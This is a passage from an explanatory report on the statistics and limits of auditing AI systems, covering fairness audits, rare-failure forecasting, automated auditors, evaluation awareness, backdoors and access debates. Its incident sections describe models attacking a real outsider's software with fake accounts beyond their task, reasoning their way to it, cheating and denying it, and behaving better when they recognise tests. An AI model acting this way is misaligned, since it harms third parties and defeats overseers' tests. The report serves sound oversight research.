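Here x can be any input the requirement covers, ℓ is the harm done by the system's answer to x, and η is the most harm allowed. A larger random sample estimates an average more precisely. But the worst answer in a sample shows only that the true worst case is at least that bad.

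One success therefore proves that a system can do something, so a single leaked private detail disproves the bank's claim that its system never reveals any. Failing to find one shows only that this tester didn't succeed with these questions in the time available.

### An eight-point gap in approvals

An auditor runs a lender's model on 500 randomly chosen applications from each of two groups. The model approves 60 per cent of one group and 52 per cent of the other, a gap of 8 percentage points. Another random sample would give a slightly different gap, and the standard error measures how much it would typically vary:

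√(0.60 × 0.40 / 500 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 500) = 0.031

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 2 to 14 points. If the auditor repeated the exercise many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true gap.

The interval excludes zero, so the auditor has good evidence of some gap. But if the lender had promised a gap of at most 5 points, the result would be harder to interpret, because the interval includes gaps above and below 5 points.

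Cen and Alur treat such an audit as a hypothesis test, which starts from a presumption and abandons it only if the evidence against it is strong. If the auditor presumes that the lender complies, the lender passes, because about 17 per cent of samples this size would show a gap of 8 points or more even if the true gap were exactly 5. If the auditor presumes that the lender doesn't comply, the lender has to show that the gap is below 5 points, and it fails on the same applications.

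Cen and Alur compare this choice to the burden of proof in law. A lender has reason to volunteer evidence if it must prove its compliance, but not if the auditor presumes it innocent.

The auditor also sets a tolerance, the proportion of compliant lenders that the test may wrongly flag as non-compliant. With a tolerance of 5 per cent and 500 applications per group, a test that presumes compliance would flag a lender with a true gap of 8 points about one time in four. With 5,000 applications per group, it would do so about nine times in ten. These calculations assume that the applications are independent random draws from the population the lender serves.

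Testing more properties makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests on a fully compliant system, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. The auditor can set a stricter threshold for each test, or treat a first alarm as a reason to investigate further.

A gap in approval rates doesn't show what caused it, since the groups may differ in income or debt. Auditors can test whether group membership itself affects the decision by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in group membership. Cen and Alur acknowledge that a black-box audit may still not show how to correct the fault, or whether the model treated a particular applicant reasonably.

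### No failures in 10,000 trials

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 10,000 randomly chosen questions and it gives no dangerous answers. As with a clean sample of training data, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

An upper bound of 3 failures per 10,000 uses still allows for up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The test can't distinguish between that many failures and none. The auditor would need about 3 billion trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in a billion.

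The bound also assumes that the test questions resemble those in actual use. If the auditor's questions were all short and in English, the result is weak evidence of how the model will respond to a user who uploads a long contract in Thai. Sampling questions from past user conversations helps, but people find new uses for a product, and attackers change their questions when the old ones stop working.

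The system must also behave the same way in the test as in use. Cen and Alur consider AI easier to audit than people in this respect, because people can change their behaviour when they know an auditor is watching. But Volkswagen's engine software also changed its behaviour when it detected a test, and some language models can now recognise one.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

An ordinary test records only whether each answer was a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to get more information from a small test by estimating each question's elicitation probability, which is the chance that an answer to it will show the behaviour being tested for. The tester can estimate this by asking the same question many times, or sometimes by reading the probabilities the model assigns to its next tokens.

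The highest elicitation probability in a set of questions tends to rise predictably as the set grows. In the pattern that Jones and colleagues use, each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies the logarithm of that probability by the same factor, bringing it closer to zero. The factor is two-thirds in this hypothetical example.

| Questions | Logarithm (base 10) of the highest probability | Highest probability | How the tester knows |
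|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see no failures. According to the forecast, at least one question among 100,000 such questions will probably produce a failure about once in every 60 attempts. To make the forecast, the researchers convert each of the ten highest elicitation probabilities, p, to a score, −log(−log p), then fit a line to the scores and extend it.

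The test of the method used 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, written by a version of Claude that was finetuned to be helpful without refusing. The method used between 100 and 1,000 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

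Small risks also add up across many questions. If each of 100,000 questions has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63 per cent.

Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact sentence, which Jones and colleagues calculated from token probabilities that are unavailable in many products. In a smaller experiment, they searched only sampled answers for a telltale keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether any question would produce the keyword more than half the time.

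The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many questions as the test, so forecasting a billion uses from a test of 1,000 would extrapolate much further than anyone has checked. Jones and colleagues also drew the test questions and the later ones from the same source, and they didn't study attackers who adapt. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that other methods for estimating rare failures typically look for one specific feature of the output, keep the prompt fixed, or need access to the model's internal activity.

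### A blinded audit of clinical models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (November 2026), Liu and Yang tested how much an auditor can learn from queries alone. They used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s. They trained some models on the earlier patients to predict death within six months, and others to predict either death or dependency. Each model used 25 facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and drowsiness.

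They trained four kinds of model for each outcome. One was logistic regression, two were built from many small decision rules (explainable boosting machines and gradient-boosted trees), and one was a small neural network. This gave eight clean models. Liu and Yang then made three copies of each and planted one flaw in every copy, for a total of 32 models and 24 flaws:

- In eight copies, the model predicted too low a risk for a subgroup, such as women with a particular loss of vision.
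- In eight, a known risk factor had the opposite of its usual effect, so that drowsiness, for instance, lowered the predicted risk.
- In eight, the predicted risk jumped or dropped at an arbitrary point, such as an age of 69.

The subgroup flaws and the jumps changed the model's log-odds by 1. Log-odds are the total that logistic regression converts into a probability. Subtracting 1 from them lowers a predicted risk of 50 per cent to 27 per cent.

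The auditor was OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra. It could write code to query a model and analyse the predictions, but it couldn't see the weights or the planted flaw. The prompt described the three kinds of problem without mentioning that any had been planted. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times, taking a median of 16 minutes, and a program judged its reports by rules Liu and Yang had fixed in advance.

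GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96 per cent). All three failures were on one model, in which the researchers had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder, the weakest of the risk factors they reversed. The three runs on each model always agreed, so they count as 24 independent cases rather than 72, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 80 to 99 per cent.

It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the program could check, 655 (60 per cent) failed, although Liu and Yang had expected at most 10 per cent to fail. The check required an average effect of at least 0.25 log-odds, enough to raise a risk from 50 to 56 per cent. Liu and Yang later sorted the failed reports.

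| What the model contained | Failed reports |
|---|---|
| The reported effect, but too small to pass | 412 |
| The reported effect, but only for some patients | 79 |
| No sign of the reported effect | 164 |

Few of the reports were therefore entirely made up, but many would have wasted a reviewer's time. Nearly all the effects that were too small were steps in models built from decision rules, which produce steps by design. GPT-6 Astra reported an average of 17 problems per run on clean models and 10 per run on flawed ones, so a long list did not indicate a flawed model. The order of the list was more useful, because the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it.

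A program that Liu and Yang wrote to find the flaws found all 24, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. The comparison favours the program because it looked only for the three kinds of flaw and used the same measures as the check. But GPT-6 Astra had also been told which kinds of problem to report, so the study doesn't show how well it would find a kind of flaw it hadn't been told about.

GPT-6 Astra also had to write a formula that imitated each model, and access to the weights helped little. For the two clean neural networks, its formulas accounted for 95.1 per cent of the variation in the networks' predictions when it had the weights and 94.7 per cent when it didn't. This comparison covers only two small networks. Liu and Yang didn't give GPT-6 Astra the weights of any flawed model, so they didn't test whether weights help an auditor find flaws.

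The audit was much worse at discovering medical facts, because an accurate description of a model includes the noise it learned. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, and only 11 per cent of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent of random pairs.

Small models that work on tables of data suit this method unusually well. Of the 25 inputs, 21 are yes-or-no answers, so an auditor can change one fact at a time and see the effect on the prediction. A query takes a fraction of a second and returns a number that nobody has to interpret, and the same patient always gets the same prediction. The planted flaws were also hard to miss, since all but one changed the predictions for at least 6 per cent of the patients.

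Behavioural tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the inputs a language model accepts. Even a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^40 sequences of ten words, and the model's answer to the same input can vary between attempts. A flaw may also affect almost no inputs. Souly and colleagues trained models on data that included 250 planted documents, and the models behaved normally unless the input contained a particular phrase. An auditor limited to queries would have had to guess that phrase to find the flaw.

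### Automated auditors for language models

Researchers can't write and read enough conversations by hand to cover everything a language model might do. Anthropic gave this as its reason for releasing Petri, an open-source testing program, in October 2025. Petri uses one language model to test another. A person writes a seed instruction, which briefly describes a situation to explore, such as an assistant discovering that the company it works for is hiding a safety problem.

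An auditor model holds a conversation with the target model. It writes the target's system prompt, plays the user and controls the tools the target can use, adapting to what the target does. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) compares frontier models available in January 2026. Two auditor models each ran 181 seed instructions once on every target model, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judges, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored every transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by doing something nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting it when questioned.

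Anthropic warns that Petri scores are meaningful mainly for comparing models, because the mix of seed instructions is largely arbitrary. If half the seeds give a model an opportunity to lie and it lies in a tenth of those conversations, it lies in 5 per cent of all transcripts. Doubling the share of such seeds would double that figure without any change in the model. Petri scores can therefore support the claim that model A deceives less than model B in these scenarios, but not that model A deceives users in 5 per cent of conversations.

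The comparison also provides little evidence about any one scenario, because each target was tested on each seed only twice. If a target misbehaved in one of every 100 attempts at a scenario, two attempts would have a 98 per cent chance of missing it. An alarming transcript is stronger evidence, because anyone can read what the model did in that situation, though not how often it would do so in use.

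Two additions address some of these limits. Bloom tests one chosen behaviour in depth by generating many scenarios and measuring how often and how severely the behaviour appears. The results still depend on how the user describes the behaviour and sets up the test, so Meridian Labs asks users in *Petri Bloom* to cite the full configuration with any result. Dish tests a model inside the software people use it with. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, the model can run in coding programs such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, with their real system prompts and tools.

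Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it to study whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people will see the results as independent of any AI company.

### Breaking into a simulated network

A test of hacking ability doesn't need a representative sample, because a single success is informative. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether OpenAI's models could break into it without human help. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the builders left no deliberate way in, unlike in the institute's earlier test network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that building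 the network took five months and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

One successful run would have proved that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into this network. It succeeded in all twelve runs, which shows that it does so reliably. If its true success rate were below 78 per cent, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding every time. The 78 per cent figure applies to Zero Energy under the test conditions, not to company networks in general.

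GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence, because it might have succeeded with more time or better tools. For example, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The AI Security Institute later saw the same model break into a hardened network. The targets were different, so both findings can be right, but Irregular's result did not show the limit of the model's ability.

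OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out this level. The AI Security Institute says its results support the "Critical" rating for both Astra models. Success on one simulated network is more direct evidence of the second ability than of the first, which involves many real systems.

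The test conditions limit what the successes prove. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The AI Security Institute had also switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public version from helping with attacks, so its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect performance with them on. To find out whether the public product would help an attacker, testers would have to turn the safeguards on and look for ways around them.

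## How behavioural tests can mislead

A behavioural test misleads when it differs from ordinary use in a way that the auditor doesn't notice or doesn't report. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, but it reported this with the results, so readers could allow for it. More tests can correct some of these problems, but others require different evidence, such as company records or access to the weights.

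### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model detects that it is being tested. Such a model may behave better during the test than in ordinary use, as Volkswagen's engine software did in laboratory emissions tests.

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. Its chief executive, Hobbhahn (2025), reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that the rate of awareness of being tested was 1 to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for the grading program during a test and reasoned about what the grader would reward. Such figures usually depend on what models write in their reasoning, so they miss awareness that a model doesn't put into words.

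Models' awareness of being tested also changes how they behave. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed this awareness and fell when they added it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because a more capable model might both recognise more tests and behave better for unrelated reasons.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists three joint projects with OpenAI. One stress-tested OpenAI's anti-scheming training, and another showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. The third found that models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for during reinforcement learning. A good score after anti-scheming training is therefore hard to interpret, because the training may have made the model more honest or only more alert to graders.

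A hypothetical model misbehaves in 20 per cent of the tests it mistakes for real situations and in none of the tests it recognises. If it recognises a fraction a of its tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 20 per cent × (1 − a). A version that recognises 10 per cent of its tests misbehaves in 18 per cent of them, and a later version that recognises 95 per cent misbehaves in 1 per cent. The measured rate has fallen by a factor of 18, though the model's behaviour in real use hasn't changed. Ten thousand more tests of the same kind would make the 1 per cent estimate more precise, but no closer to the 20 per cent rate in real use.

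More realistic tests can help. An auditor can take a real conversation, delete the last answer and have the new model write its own, so the test keeps the odd details and loose ends of real use. The method works less well for models that act on websites and files, because the auditor can't safely let an untested model act on real ones and has to simulate them. The method also needs users' conversations, which usually only the developer holds.

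Another approach is to look inside the model. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that a deceptive model able to recognise tests could appear harmless in them and behave differently after release, so outside evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access. Anthropic had already used such access in 2025 to study Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about 13 per cent of transcripts from automated tests, the model's output expressed suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found internal activity patterns associated with this recognition, suppressed them and ran tests again. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased, and the company concluded that awareness of being tested probably explained part of the model's apparent improvement over its predecessors, but not all of it.

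An auditor who repeats this experiment also needs a control, such as suppressing unrelated patterns of similar strength. Without one, the auditor can't tell whether the model misbehaves more only because the intervention damaged it.

### The UK institute's replay of its July incident

In July 2026 UK AISI gave several models hacking challenges on simulated networks and deliberately left access to the real internet on. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 failed to solve one challenge by permitted means and attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that the attacker believes the target uses. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a project run by a real developer unconnected with the test, then used fake accounts to press for its approval. The code was never approved, and UK AISI's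 *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that the attack caused no real-world harm.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute replayed the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the developer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator generated the replies from websites and tools. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm anyone.

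After about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5, when asked, usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the task. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An auditor who had only questioned the model would have received reassuring answers. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5.

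The researchers ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges to see whether the problem went beyond one incident. Each challenge began with a summary of earlier failed attempts.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 per cent | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 per cent | Out of scope or harmful |
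| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 per cent | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 per cent | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 per cent | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 per cent | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 per cent | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 per cent | Practical barriers |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was testing their alignment, meaning whether they reliably act as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs. When researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 per cent of the time. Both rates were higher for the newer models.

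XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed to the drop in attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit training, because the newer models' awareness could also explain the drop.

By a rough calculation, Mythos 5.1 would have had to recognise about 99.5 per cent of its tests for awareness alone to explain its attack rate of 0.3 per cent. This assumes that a model never attacks once it recognises a test, that Mythos 5 recognised only the 2 per cent of tests in which it said so, and that both models had the same tendency to attack in tests they did not recognise. On these assumptions, that tendency was about 61 per cent. Such frequent recognition is possible, since a model can recognise a test without writing so, but a smaller effect of awareness combined with some real improvement would fit the figures as well. Suppressing the newer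 models' recognition of tests, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, would do more to resolve the disagreement than running another 100 scenarios.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. A model may attack websites it believes are fake because it thinks nobody will suffer. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 per cent for the other models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay. They point out that its attacks in the 100 scenarios still broke the limits of its task, even if it correctly judged that the targets were simulated.

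They recommend treating such attacks as important evidence whatever the model says about being in a simulation, because it can be wrong about that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The instructions in those tests told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

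### Behaviour under rare conditions

Researchers have shown that a model can behave well in ordinary tests and misbehave only when a rare condition occurs. UK AISI similarly raises the possibility that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and acknowledges that its methods might not catch this.

More tests help only if some of them create the condition that triggers the behaviour. Records of what a model has already done cover far more situations than anyone could invent, but a search of them can still miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. That search left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access, and a fourth incident was found among them in August.

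Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but this isn't the chance that Claude attacks when it can, because most of the transcripts probably offered no opportunity. The result also depends on whether the first scan flagged the right transcripts and whether Claude correctly judged its own family of models. An outside auditor could test both steps by planting known incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds. Even a perfect search would cover only conditions that have already occurred.

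### When the tested system is not the one in use

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a second-place ranking on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The ranked model was an experimental version of Maverick, tuned for conversation, that differed from the version the public could download. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, but LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena later tested it.

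LMArena's ranking came from real votes, so it was good evidence about the experimental version of the model, but more votes wouldn't have made it evidence about the public version. LMArena needed to know which weights it had tested, and then to test the public ones.

When a developer publishes a model's weights and other companies run them for customers, tests of the published weights may not show how those companies' services behave. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services with those of four Llama models run from Meta's published weights. The answers from 11 services followed a measurably different pattern.

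Suppose the published weights answer "yes" to a question in 70 of 100 attempts, and a commercial service does so in 55. The standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 15 points or more would arise by chance about three times in 100 if the two systems were the same. By repeating the comparison with many questions, an auditor can become much more certain whether the systems differ, but not why they differ. The service may have stored the weights with fewer digits to save money, or added a prompt, and the auditor would have to ask for its configuration to find out. If a developer keeps its weights secret, outsiders have nothing to compare the service with.

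Testers can also deliberately leave out part of the product. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the institute turned off the classifiers designed to block unauthorised hacking so that it could measure what the model would attempt without them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the institute's 43 runs with its usual cyber safeguards disabled. UK AISI notes that the models in the July incident were not commercially available in the configurations it tested. The nine runs are therefore evidence of the model's tendencies, but only weak evidence of how often a customer's copy would get as far.

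All these differences can arise without any intention to deceive. *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, Godinot's doctoral thesis, studies providers that do intend to deceive. In its model, an auditor wants to know whether a system treats groups differently, and the provider wants to appear fair to the auditor while giving its users the system it prefers. The provider might alter the answers the auditor sees, or change the system after the audit.

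If a provider replaces a system after an audit, the audit guarantees only that the new system will give the same answers on the inputs the auditor tried, and only if the provider is required to keep those answers the same. What the audit implies about other inputs depends on the type of model. For example, a lender's model might score 16 kinds of applicant, defined by four yes-or-no questions. If the model adds a fixed number of points for each "yes" to a starting value, five well-chosen scores determine all 16, but if it stores a separate score for each kind of applicant, the same five scores place no limit on the other 11.

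Knowing the type of model helps an auditor, but Godinot found that it often isn't enough. The thesis compares four families of model on three datasets, all much smaller than language models. For the more flexible families, testing a random sample of inputs left the provider considerable room to change how it treated different groups after the audit. A dishonest provider would also lose little accuracy, less than one percentage point in nearly every combination of model and dataset.

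Godinot also considers an auditor with a labelled dataset, where the right answers are known. A provider that alters its answers to look fair may make them less accurate or unlike those of any plausible honest model, and the auditor can check for either problem. The thesis measures how much unfairness a provider could still hide at different levels of scrutiny. An auditor who suspects that the system changed after the audit can compare its answers with earlier ones. A simple baseline for this comparison matched or outperformed most of the published methods Godinot tested.

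Repeating tests at unannounced times makes later changes to the system easier to detect, and testing through ordinary customer accounts makes it harder for a provider to treat the auditor differently. But an auditor who has only the answers must still trust that they come from the system customers use, and collecting more answers the same way doesn't change this. Deployment records and access to the running system provide direct evidence of which system customers are using.

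### Testing only the final checkpoint

Outside testers have often received a model shortly before its public release, after training had ended. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because staff may already have used the model inside the company for a long time, and some of the worst risks arise during that internal use. A misaligned model might start running copies of itself without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo cites the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development than any test of a final checkpoint would take place.

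If training lasts 100 days, staff start using the model on day 40, and outsiders receive it on day 95, even a perfect test at release comes after 55 days of internal use. The final checkpoint may also differ from the one staff used. Apollo's research with OpenAI found that a model's preference for what the grader wants can grow during reinforcement learning, so a late test might find a problem an early one would have missed, or the other way round.

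Earlier and more frequent tests would close part of this gap. UK AISI suggests testing when a model exceeds the previous best results on general benchmarks, during training or after release. It also suggests testing after a developer makes a major update or adds a tool such as web search, and when outside developments let users do more with a model. Repeated testing costs more than a single test, and each result applies to a version that the developer may replace within days. A developer would also have to let outsiders use models that it regards as trade secrets.

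Apollo points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs and how staff respond to alarming behaviour. Even daily tests would miss these, because the model's answers don't show them. An auditor could check the monitoring coverage by comparing a list of all running copies with the monitoring records, and the staff response by reading how past alerts were handled.

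Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make before it continues developing frontier models: (1) training didn't reward subverting the developer's controls, (2) strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to subvert them, (3) the model never tried to do so during internal use, and (4) if the model reasoned about doing so, monitoring would detect it. Only the second claim is mainly about test results. The first requires training records, the third requires logs of internal use, and the fourth requires evidence about both the model's reasoning and the people or programs that monitor it.

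Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants developers to let in evaluators like itself, and in November 2026 it announced a four-month pilot inside OpenAI. But its point about timing applies equally to a regulator or another firm that sees only the final checkpoint.

### Outputs without causes

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored zero on the 100 simulated challenges. Opus 5.5's stated reasons for not attacking were mainly that an attack would be out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5's were mainly practical barriers. If those reasons are genuine, GPT-5.5 might attack in an easier setting where Opus 5.5 might not. An auditor who saw only the scores would have treated the two models alike.

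Models don't reliably explain their reasons when asked. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in an earlier UK AISI study cheated on hacking tasks, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. The reasoning a model writes while working may be more informative, because the model isn't answering an accusation. But that reasoning still comes from the model under investigation, and Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear how to verify it. They also say they couldn't have understood the July incident without it.

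In August, UK AISI said in its report on the incident, which Willison quotes, that it was uncertain how far Mythos 5 had recognised that it was acting against real people. The replay narrowed the possibilities by changing one part of the situation at a time. Adding evidence that the developer was real usually didn't stop the attack, which suggests that a lack of such evidence was not the only reason Mythos 5 had attacked.

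The researchers then examined how the models justified themselves and listed 15 arguments they considered clearly invalid. In one, Mythos 5 concluded that the project's maintainer must be an AI because of a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Every invalid argument they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 also used more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they say that is difficult to analyse.

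More tests can help identify the circumstances that produce a behaviour, provided they vary those circumstances deliberately. They provide much weaker evidence of how the model acquired the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured completing tasks over respecting limits, but lacked the training information to confirm it. An auditor with access to the grader and a sample of scored attempts could check whether attempts that broke those limits earned high scores.

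Apollo Research proposes that an independent reviewer could examine this kind of sensitive material and publish only the conclusion. It accepts that developers know their training runs far better than an outsider could, but argues that building models doesn't provide the expertise needed to recognise how scheming develops. Finding a faulty reward would not show that it caused the attacks, since models can pick up bad behaviour from training that never directly rewarded it. The most direct check would be to retrain the model with a corrected grader and repeat the same 100 challenges, but only the developer could do that for a model the size of Mythos 5.

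## Experiments that gave auditors different access

Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors who see only inputs and outputs can't audit an AI system rigorously. Cen and colleagues hold that black-box access to the finished model is "more than enough" in many cases. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over a draft of its AI Act, Google wrote that there would "always be better methods" of verifying an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

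### The case for each side

Casper and colleagues note that a model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. An auditor with black-box access has to guess which inputs matter, and these guesses have often missed backdoors and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards). A developer that knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor can't test the parts of a product separately, so a filter may hide what the model would do without it.

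Access to the weights makes some searches much faster. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether adding some 20-token ending to a request would stop a model from refusing it. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 2 million ways to change a single token of the ending, and an auditor with only black-box access has to try them one query at a time. An auditor with the weights can run the model once, calculate backwards through it, and get a rough estimate of what all 2 million changes would do. If this search still fails, that is better evidence that the model is robust than a failed black-box search would be. An auditor with the weights can also finetune the model briefly to see whether it has dangerous abilities that it normally doesn't show.

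Black-box audits have the advantage of testing what people use. Cen and colleagues compare a black-box auditor to someone who crash-tests a car without inspecting every component. Such an auditor needs less technical skill and learns fewer trade secrets, so a company has less reason to refuse an audit. Cen and colleagues also suggest capping the number of queries, because someone with unlimited queries could in theory reconstruct the model.

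The two positions are more similar than they seem. Cen and colleagues would also give auditors limited, carefully chosen access to the training data and procedure. Their main examples are properties of outputs, such as whether a system treats racial groups differently, while Casper and colleagues worry most about rare failures and hidden abilities.

Google's sentence compares testing with reading source code. Testing is usually the better way to assess a frontier model's performance, because the code doesn't contain the learned rules. But the comparison leaves out the weights and the training data, so it doesn't justify withholding them. "Always" is also too strong, since a defence expert found a hidden function in New York's DNA software by reading the code.

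### A hidden objective and four teams

Researchers can compare kinds of access directly by planting a flaw in a model, giving auditors different access to it and seeing who finds the flaw. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained a language model on text describing errors in reward models, the models that score answers during reinforcement learning. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors, and it also began to exploit others that were only described in the text. Finally, they trained it to conceal this objective when questioned.

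Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was or how the researchers had trained it in. Three teams found it, using methods that included searching the training data, examining the model's internal activity and provoking revealing answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho treat the result as a comparison of access, because the three successful teams had access to the weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model.

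The result fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but one game with four teams is weak evidence. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there would still have been a one in four chance that it was the team without access. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so the game can't show whether either one alone would have been enough to find the objective, which a company deciding what to give auditors would want to know.

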